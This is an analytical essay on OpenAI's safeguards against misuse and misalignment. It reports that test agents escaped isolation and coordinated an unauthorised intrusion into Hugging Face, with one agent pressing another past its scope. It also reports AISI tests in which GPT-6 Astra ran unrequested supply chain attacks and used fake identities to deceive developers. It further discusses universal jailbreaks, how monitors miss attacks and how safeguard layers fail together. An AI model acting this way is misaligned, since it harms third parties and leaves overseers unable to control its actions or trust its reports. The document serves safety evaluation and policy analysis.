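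OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Some agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of finding a solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The visit was short for such a complicated incident, but it means that the account doesn't rest entirely on OpenAI's word.

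The incident also included a form of subversion without a human adversary. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one exchange, an agent paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI presumably meant people when it described subversion by "an adversary", but a misaligned model can also pressure other models.

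OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and had run the test without the classifiers that block such activity in its products. It did this because its framework calls for testing a model's maximum capabilities. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning was also incomplete. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered all uses of models with tools.

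This left isolation as the main protection, so OpenAI was relying on the claim about system architecture. When that claim failed, few other safeguards remained. Trust-based access didn't help, because the people running the test were OpenAI's own staff and nothing suggests that any of them meant harm. This is a clear example of why OpenAI can't treat vetting as an answer to misalignment.

The breach also shows how much the two sets of safeguards overlap. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time, which included refusals and classifiers it had developed against cyber abuse, would have prevented the incident. When OpenAI weakened them to measure what a malicious user could do, it also removed protection against a model that acted on its own. Outsiders can't easily verify OpenAI's judgement, but it is plausible, because refusing to write an attack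 works whether the attack was the user's idea or the model's.

OpenAI may not have broken its own rules. Version 2 requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, and a capability test may not count as deployment. If it doesn't, the framework called for testing a model with hardly any refusals but did not require the safeguards that would have made the test safe. This is a more serious weakness than a poor distinction between misuse and misalignment, because OpenAI could have kept that distinction and still required oversight whenever it reduced a model's refusals.

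According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the full investigation on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

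OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is a fairly easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. An incident in September was a better test. When a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

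OpenAI has since started to organise its protections by stage, from training to release, as well as by route. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it says it should not rely on isolation alone and that frontier training should have no live internet access. Protection by stage would close the gap that left the July test uncovered, because every stage would need some protection whether or not it counted as a deployment. OpenAI would still need separate evidence for misuse and misalignment at each stage.

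### AISI's tests of unrequested attacks

AISI found similar behaviour in Astra before its public release. It gave models security tests in a simulated environment and looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software in order to reach the people who use it. These attacks were outside the scope of the tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed one:

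| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets elsewhere. OpenAI's framework counts harmful actions and deception as evidence of misalignment, so by that standard these results count against any claim that Astra is safe because of its values or its obedience to instructions.

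OpenAI had drawn a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but in AISI's tests Astra did worse than Sol.

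Both results may be right, because they measure different behaviour. OpenAI had worked on training its models to respect security restrictions, and it based its test on a known incident. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of cheating without learning to avoid supply chain attacks. AISI says that past incidents are valuable for testing models, but that finding new kinds of failure remains an urgent and unsolved problem. A developer that tests only for its last incident could easily overestimate the safety of a model that scores zero.

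AISI's figures don't predict how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block this activity, and it warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The model was also unsupervised. It often asked for permission before attacking, and a person might have said no, but it got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 attacked less often but never asked, so Astra was in one respect easier to supervise.

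OpenAI's two routes don't clearly cover a user who answers these requests for permission by telling the agent to use its best judgement, without reading what it proposes to do. That user is careless but not malicious. OpenAI's definition of instruction alignment puts most of the responsibility on the model, which should follow even vague instructions without causing severe harm. This is the right default for a developer, because retraining one model is easier than making millions of customers read every request. But a customer who repeatedly approves attacks without looking is also a risk, and OpenAI could reasonably limit that customer's access without accusing them of anything.

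## Can a developer show that misuse safeguards work?

A safeguard against malicious users that stops every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody tried. Tests for unrequested attacks by a model have the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's own test for these but did badly in AISI's, which looked for a different kind.

Of the three claims OpenAI can make about misuse, robustness is the easiest to test before release. A developer can pay skilled people to attack the safeguards and record how long they take to get past them. It has to test usage monitoring by sending realistic attacks through the whole process, including the human reviewers, and timing the response. Most of the evidence for trust-based access can only come after release.

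### The first High release in biology

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. It was the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was a little better, so OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution.

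OpenAI thought the most likely attacker was someone who would keep asking for dangerous biological help over weeks or months. It put four obstacles in that person's way:

1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons, and to give no detailed practical help on "dual-use" topics, which serve both medicine and weapons.
2. A fast classifier checked all traffic for anything to do with biology.
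3. A slower reasoning model examined whatever the classifier flagged, and blocked answers that fell into a dangerous category.
4. Automated systems and human experts looked for accounts to ban. OpenAI could report extreme cases to the police.

OpenAI published these results for the first three:

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Prompts by biologists trying to break the model | 87.9% safe answers |
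| Refusal training | Difficult prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers |
| Fast classifier | A sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

The model gave an unsafe answer to about one in eight of the biologists' prompts, and OpenAI relied on the other safeguards to stop those answers. The reasoning monitor missed about one in six of the dangerous cases in its test, and about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous cases. Most of the test material was deliberately difficult, so the figures probably understate how well the safeguards handle an unskilled attacker. They are a better estimate of how the safeguards would handle a skilled attacker, who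 would look for the difficult cases.

OpenAI also tested the fourth obstacle by sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. The process queued every active red-teamer for high-risk human review, and staff then banned the accounts. This is direct evidence for usage monitoring because the test covered the staff as well as the software. But someone who spends two days trying to extract weapons advice is easier to notice than someone who asks three careful questions a week. OpenAI doesn't report how long it took to ban the accounts.

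Another test measured how much the protected model helped beginners. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about making anthrax and abrin, a plant poison. They had ordinary search tools for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The average score on abrin was 44.7 per cent without the model and 50.5 per cent with it. The corresponding scores on anthrax were 37.8 and 36.9 per cent.

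OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large benefit, of 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. These results are evidence against a benefit that large, and not just a failure to find one, because the reverse test, of whether the benefit was smaller than that, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. A smaller benefit remains possible. OpenAI used the result to argue that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous help from harmless-looking pieces over many sessions. An hour-long quiz is weak support for that, because OpenAI expects a real attempt to take weeks or months.

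### Outside testers

OpenAI recruited 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Readers can't calculate a success rate from these counts because OpenAI reports the number of submissions but not the number of attempts.

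FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defence. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

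AISI found more serious weaknesses. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on many different forbidden requests, which is what OpenAI's patient attacker would need.

AISI had several advantages over a real attacker. OpenAI gave AISI's testers its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. Testers with this much help should find more weaknesses than a real attacker would in the same time, so the seven jailbreaks somewhat overstate the danger. An attack that took an expert 200 hours would be much less worrying than one that took two, but OpenAI doesn't report how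 many hours AISI needed.

Once OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses, the test results apply only to an earlier version of the system. The new version is presumably safer, but only another round of attacks can show by how much. If each of several rounds finds fewer jailbreaks for the same effort, the developer has some evidence that fewer weaknesses remain. A total of seven jailbreaks over four rounds doesn't show whether later rounds found fewer for the same effort.

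OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimised because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of publicly discovered ones through its bug bounty and other channels. The last reason applies to hobbyists and researchers, who often publish what they find. A terrorist would keep a working jailbreak secret, so OpenAI would have to detect it in its own traffic.

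### Figures for Astra and its successor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the corresponding biology results for its September 2026 model, together with a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: safe answers to the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
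| OpenAI: harmless requests not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: refusals of requests it thought a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI and SecureBio both found that Astra refused dangerous and harmless requests more often than its predecessor. SecureBio counted many more failures than OpenAI, even though it tested Astra with added safeguards and OpenAI tested the model alone. This is most likely because they used different standards, since OpenAI tests against its own policy and SecureBio decided for itself which requests deserved a refusal. SecureBio also notes that the answers it counts as failures vary in how dangerous they are. Readers can therefore learn little from a score of 99.8 per cent unless they know who chose the questions.

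A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model resists an attacker who can try again. Astra's refusal rate in the cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. The real odds would be lower for most people, because the test used unusually strong attacks and left out the classifiers that protect the product. Another OpenAI test measures resistance to repeated attempts better. An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attack within the attacker's budget. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

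For Astra, OpenAI also reported that part of its own red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. The automated attackers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing. Four private organisations then looked for jailbreaks that got past the policy and left the model capable enough to help with hacking. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

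The second criterion is sensible because some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers become useless, and a developer that counted them as full failures would waste effort preventing them. But the criterion also narrows what counts as a failure, so "no qualifying jailbreaks" is a weaker result than "no jailbreaks".

Safeguards can weaken from one release to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how its two November 2026 models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He thought OpenAI deserved credit for reporting this plainly and that the adjustment solved part of the problem. A developer that had relied on the September results for the November models would have missed the regressions.

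### Evidence about trusted users

OpenAI has published the least about whether the people it trusts are trustworthy. The third claim in the ChatGPT agent system card was "access control", but this meant preventing the theft of a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The company was still building its trusted access programme for biology. It judged that the programme would add minimal risk because OpenAI would impose strict conditions and check each applicant's security, which describes the vetting but doesn't test whether it works.

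OpenAI measured how much robustness it gives up when it offers Astra to approved defenders. Under a configuration called Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept attacks (working demonstrations that a flaw is real), up from 2.4 per cent. It completed 76.9 per cent of requests for simulated attacks of the kind security teams commission, up from 7.4 per cent. Even with this configuration, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks. For the tasks Daybreak Blue allows, OpenAI can no longer argue that users won't get help, so it has to rely on who they are and on monitoring.

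A clean record would help, but it would take a long time to become convincing. Suppose 1,000 vetted organisations used such a model for a year and OpenAI found no misuse. By a standard statistical rule, OpenAI could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such organisations misuse the model in a year. Three in 1,000 would be far too many if the misuse were getting help with a biological weapon. The calculation also depends on OpenAI noticing any misuse and on the next 1,000 customers resembling the first. Someone might also take over a trusted customer's account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model for Astra.

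### Rare misuse and false alarms

A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms that a single monitor raises when misuse is rare. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations, of which ten are malicious. The first monitor catches 95 per cent of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. A second monitor with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged.

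| | Innocent conversations | Malicious conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 99,999,990 | 10 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | About 100,000 | 9.5 on average |
| Flagged by both monitors | About 100 | 9 on average |

After the first monitor, only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 16,000 hours. After the second monitor, about one alarm in 12 is real, and reviewing them all would take about 18 hours. However, the two monitors together miss about one malicious conversation in ten, compared with one in 20 for the first alone.

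The improvement depends on the two monitors' false alarms being unrelated, and often they won't be. A virologist who asks about growing a virus may trigger both monitors for the same reason. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms, rather than 0.1 per cent, reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent conversations instead of 100.

The same arithmetic applies to the precision figures for ChatGPT agent, which don't carry over to the real world. About 65 per cent of the reasoning monitor's alarms were correct, but OpenAI measured this on a collection with many dangerous examples. In ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer, a far larger share of its alarms would normally be false. An outsider would need the false alarm rate on real traffic to predict the workload.

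### When layers fail together

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they have several. Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers, each of which misses 5 per cent of dangerous requests. If the layers fail independently, 0.0125 per cent of dangerous requests get past all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or one in 8,000. If all three layers miss the same requests, 5 per cent get through, or one in 20, which is no better than a single layer.

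The actual rate will usually lie somewhere in between. If the second layer missed half of what got past the first, and the third missed half of what was left, the three together would let through 1.25 per cent. That is a quarter of what one layer alone would let through, but 100 times the figure from simple multiplication.

How a developer connects the layers also matters. In ChatGPT agent, the reasoning monitor examined only what the fast classifier had flagged, so a request that got past the classifier avoided both. Multiplying their recall gives about 80 per cent for the pair, lower than either alone. This is a rough estimate because OpenAI measured the two on different material, and a dangerous request is probably easier to recognise as biology than an average one. Running the slow monitor only on flagged requests saves a lot of computing, but unlike the model's own refusals, it doesn't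 add a second chance to catch an attacker.

Universal jailbreaks make averages misleading in another way. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, most people may fail every time while one person with a working universal jailbreak succeeds almost every time and could get help with an entire project. The average would be the same if every attacker had a 5 per cent chance on each attempt. For this reason OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer than about a reusable method.

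Developers can try to make their safeguards less likely to fail on the same inputs. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and other protections to "decorrelate" them. FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure concerned the same problem in the earlier product. Separate training should help, but the best way to find out whether it has worked is to attack the complete system and count how often an input that beats one layer also beats the next. Separate results for each layer, like those in the system card for ChatGPT agent, can't show how often that happens.

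### Detection in practice

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. It had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations.

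Under OpenAI's definitions, robustness failed, because the hackers got the help they wanted, and usage monitoring partly worked. Anthropic stopped the campaign far below the level of severe harm, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. A similar delay in a biological case could be much worse. Anthropic caught this campaign, so it can't show how many others went unnoticed.

Companies that copy models provide a larger test of monitoring. They use distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Doing this without permission matters for misuse because the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. Many copiers want the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

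OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, citing the company's post of 20 November 2026, reported that OpenAI takes action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in such campaigns. These totals show that OpenAI can detect copying on a large scale, but not what share of it OpenAI detects. A high weekly total could mean that monitoring works well or that banned users keep coming back.

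According to Anthropic, banned users can return through commercial resellers, which run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one as soon as Anthropic bans it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Anthropic's model with unrelated customers' requests, which made the copying harder to spot. A small group planning an attack couldn't build a network like that, but it might be able to buy access from one.

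One campaign is documented well enough to show how long disruption took. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the volume stayed low until 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests matching the campaign's pattern, and OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI therefore stopped the campaign about three days after the surge but almost four weeks after it began. The average user in the surge sent only about four of these requests, so a rule that flagged heavy use by single accounts would probably have missed most of them. A terrorist's questions might never cause a surge, so they could be harder to detect.

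OpenAI also published the results of automated attacks that tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier answer, which are more informative than the number of accounts. The attacks succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OKdiario reports that the success rate for reasoning in progress fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, and that OpenAI used six attacking models. Because OpenAI reports results from before and after the change, an outsider can see that these safeguards made a large difference against these attacks. It is less clear how much they limit the spread of dangerous skills. In OpenAI's experiment, a student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first than one trained on what ordinary users see. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest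 level of computing OpenAI tested.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Recall, refusal rates and red-team hours don't by themselves show that safeguards work, but a developer can use them as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, so it gave up the inability case there and had to make a control case.

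Clymer and colleagues work through a control case for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The developer aims to show that its model, with safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get dangerous help.
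2. The developer puts that estimate into a mathematical model of "uplift", the extra success that attackers would have because of the AI. More effort per answer means that more attackers give up or run out of time.
3. It compares the resulting risk with the threshold.
4. It keeps measuring after release. If evasion becomes easier, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to respond before the risk crosses the threshold.

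To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and that a model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by one in 1,000. The model would then cause one extra attack a year on average. Now suppose red-teamers need 50 hours to extract each useful answer, and an attack requires 20 answers. An attacker would have to spend 1,000 hours on evasion alone. If only 5 per cent would persist that long, the average falls to one extra attack every 20 years.

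If someone then published a jailbreak that cut the work to one hour per answer, perhaps half the attackers would persist, and the rate would rise to one extra attack every two years. A developer that fixed the problem within a month would limit the added risk to about 0.04 attacks, while one that needed a year would lose almost half the benefit of its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues use a reaction time of one month, but call it an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's own cautious estimate.

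This is a large improvement on a list of test scores, because a reader can see which number to dispute. But the estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The red team is at least as good as the attackers, or the developer can correct for the difference. A well-funded state team could need far fewer hours.
- The test requests resemble the help that a real project would need.
- The developer notices when evasion becomes easier. A bounty helps only if the people who find jailbreaks report them.
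- It can repair the safeguards in time.
- The estimates of how many people would attack, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed are roughly right.

A developer can test the first four assumptions to some extent. It can hire several red teams and compare their results, ask biologists to check the test requests, plant a known jailbreak to see whether its monitoring detects it, and measure how long its repairs take. The last assumption is much harder to test because mass-casualty attacks are rare, and nobody has good data on people who considered one and gave up. Experts have to estimate the numbers, and the calculated risk is proportional to some of them. If the example had 10,000 potential attackers instead of 1,000, the same safeguards would allow one extra attack every two years.

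The public evidence for OpenAI's models would supply only some of the figures for such a calculation. FAR.AI's 40 hours without a complete bypass is one of them, though it is far less than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to spend. The effort behind AISI's seven jailbreaks isn't public. OpenAI could publish the hours per jailbreak without describing any of the methods, and that would support its claim of robustness more than a more precise refusal rate would.

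## Which access controls are proportionate?

Even with good evidence about a safeguard, a developer must still decide which users should face it. A refusal that suits the general public can stop a hospital's security team from doing its job, but the freedom that team needs could be dangerous if malicious users had it. Appendix C.1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists conditions that OpenAI can vary by user, such as rate limits (caps on how much someone can use a model), fine-tuning and access to the weights, but it gives no rule for choosing among them.

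Two passages in OpenAI's policies together suggest a workable definition, under which an access control is proportionate if it reduces the risk enough and no lighter control would. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk" and says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm.

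Under this definition, a developer can consider honest users' needs when choosing between two controls that are both safe enough, but those needs don't justify a control that is too weak. OpenAI has also used a looser standard. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment, then argues that giving defenders access is crucial "despite these risks". Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but it is harder to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, which contains no exception for useful models.

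### What a developer has to weigh

Whichever standard it uses, a developer has to consider at least six things:

- How severe the worst outcome would be.
- What the model adds to the tools attackers already have. The Safety Advisory Group looks at other companies' models for this reason, since withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little.
- How many people would get access, and what kind of people they are.
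- Whether the developer could undo a mistake. It can close an account in minutes, but it can't take back an answer or a copy of the weights.
- How much defenders would gain.
- What honest users would lose through refusals, delays and paperwork.

OpenAI mentions most of these in its policies but doesn't explain how to weigh them against each other. It says it adapts its research safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. Two developers could follow that rule, agree on every fact and still choose different controls, because one gives more weight to a defender losing a week.

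### From terms of use to no release

OpenAI notes in the framework's change log that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Access controls are the clearest case, because they leave the model unchanged and limit who can use which parts of it. The table lists the controls roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Control | Malicious users it can stop | Malicious users it misses |
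| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of use | People who would rather not break a contract | Anyone already planning a crime |
| Rate limits | A gang that needs the model for thousands of targets | Someone who needs a few good answers |
| Account history | Newcomers with suspicious requests, and users with a bad record | A patient attacker who behaves normally for months, or buys an old account |
| Identity checks | People who fear arrest, and banned users trying to return | People with clean records, false papers or a friendly government |
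| Vetted organisations | Lone attackers and groups without a real business | A dishonest employee, or a thief who takes over the account |
| Separate model versions | Everyone without approval for the permissive version | Approved users who turn hostile |
| Restricted fine-tuning | Customers who would train the refusals away | Anyone who can jailbreak the model as it is |
| No release | Every outside customer | Insiders, thieves and people who use another company's model |

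Controls lower in the table burden honest users more, but they aren't always better at stopping attackers. A rate limit doesn't affect most people and could badly hamper a ransomware gang, but it would hardly slow a terrorist who needs 20 answers. Restricting fine-tuning also affects few customers, since most don't need to retrain a model to write emails or fix code.

Identity checks work mainly by making people afraid of being caught. OpenAI lists them as a way "to enable traceability" and to stop banned people from opening new accounts at scale. They should therefore deter an amateur the police can reach much more than a hacker whose government tolerates attacks on foreigners. Giving people access through an organisation adds some supervision, because an employer can record what its staff do and could lose its own access if one of them misuses the model.

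To give approved users a separate version, a developer sometimes trains a special model with abilities or habits that the public version lacks. Other times, it offers everyone the same model and relaxes the refusals for approved users. A jailbreak of the public version is more dangerous in the second case, because the attacker gets the model's full ability.

### How OpenAI's cyber programme grew

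OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said it was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but those figures are the intended size, not the number admitted.

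Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes two ways to join the program. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply through an OpenAI representative. Both routes gave access to existing models with fewer refusals. OpenAI first offered vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also analyse compiled software without its source code.

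By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presents as "proportional safeguards and access". The post illustrates them with a flaw that researchers had already disclosed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the flaw. The version for approved defenders wrote one but refused to help use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live systems and tested it on a local service. These limits are sensible because a demonstration on your own test machine helps you check a repair, whereas an attack on a live system could target somebody else. Even approved defenders faced blocks on stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting third parties' systems.

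In June, OpenAI restricted access much more tightly. *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company started with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and told the government who they were. The Next Web put the number at 20. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks, so this was more a delay in general access than a separate access tier.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

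On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates on the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. By late November, the tiers described on OpenAI's help page looked like this:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
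| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Business and enterprise organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing your own code | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Simulated attacks, building and testing exploits |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
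| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. For this kind of work, Blue access barely differs from public access. Nearly all the added danger comes with Red access, so OpenAI's stricter entry rules for it make sense.

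Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. The key guards against someone taking over a trusted account, which an identity check alone can't do. OpenAI first set a 1 September deadline for the keys, but later gave existing users until 1 October, according to its help page.

Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor measures usefulness rather than trustworthiness. It favors a company whose software protects millions of people over a clinic that wants to protect itself, and it is hard to reconcile with the April promise of objective criteria. Rationing access this way is still defensible if each additional user adds some risk, though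 OpenAI could be more open about doing so.

OpenAI also limits what approved customers can do. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, so working at an approved company isn't enough to give a dishonest employee access. Customers can't resell Daybreak or build it into products for others. Users of GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must also connect from approved IP addresses.

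OpenAI has tightened some of its access rules since the launch. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few still had Red as an exception. But OpenAI has loosened access through other companies' platforms. In April it warned that it might restrict permissive models there because it had less visibility into who was using them and why. Four months later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that both tiers were available on Amazon's cloud. This is reasonable if Amazon's customers face equivalent checks and monitoring, but otherwise it is a weak point.

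Verification also creates work for honest users. After an error by OpenAI, some Blue users received emails asking them to verify themselves again. OpenAI apologised, but said that it would assess these users under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee restored access. A defender could lose the tool during an incident through no fault of their own.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in which customers it approves. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. A developer that profits from approved customers has a reason to overestimate how much good they do, but also to avoid a scandal involving one of them. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone isn't enough to get access.

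### The public version of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely despite its Critical rating, but reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Splitting the model in this way is more targeted than withholding it. Most people who want Astra to write software or analyse a contract lose little if it refuses to build an exploit. OpenAI also reserves Astra's strictest refusals for people it has flagged as potentially high risk. But this approach depends on the refusals working, because the public model still has the dangerous ability.

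Defenders bore more of the burden. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended, and planned to extend advanced use to Daybreak Blue customers after the testers. More than two months later, those customers still had Astra only with standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on the change. They can get fewer refusals by switching to GPT-6 Sol, but it is a weaker model.

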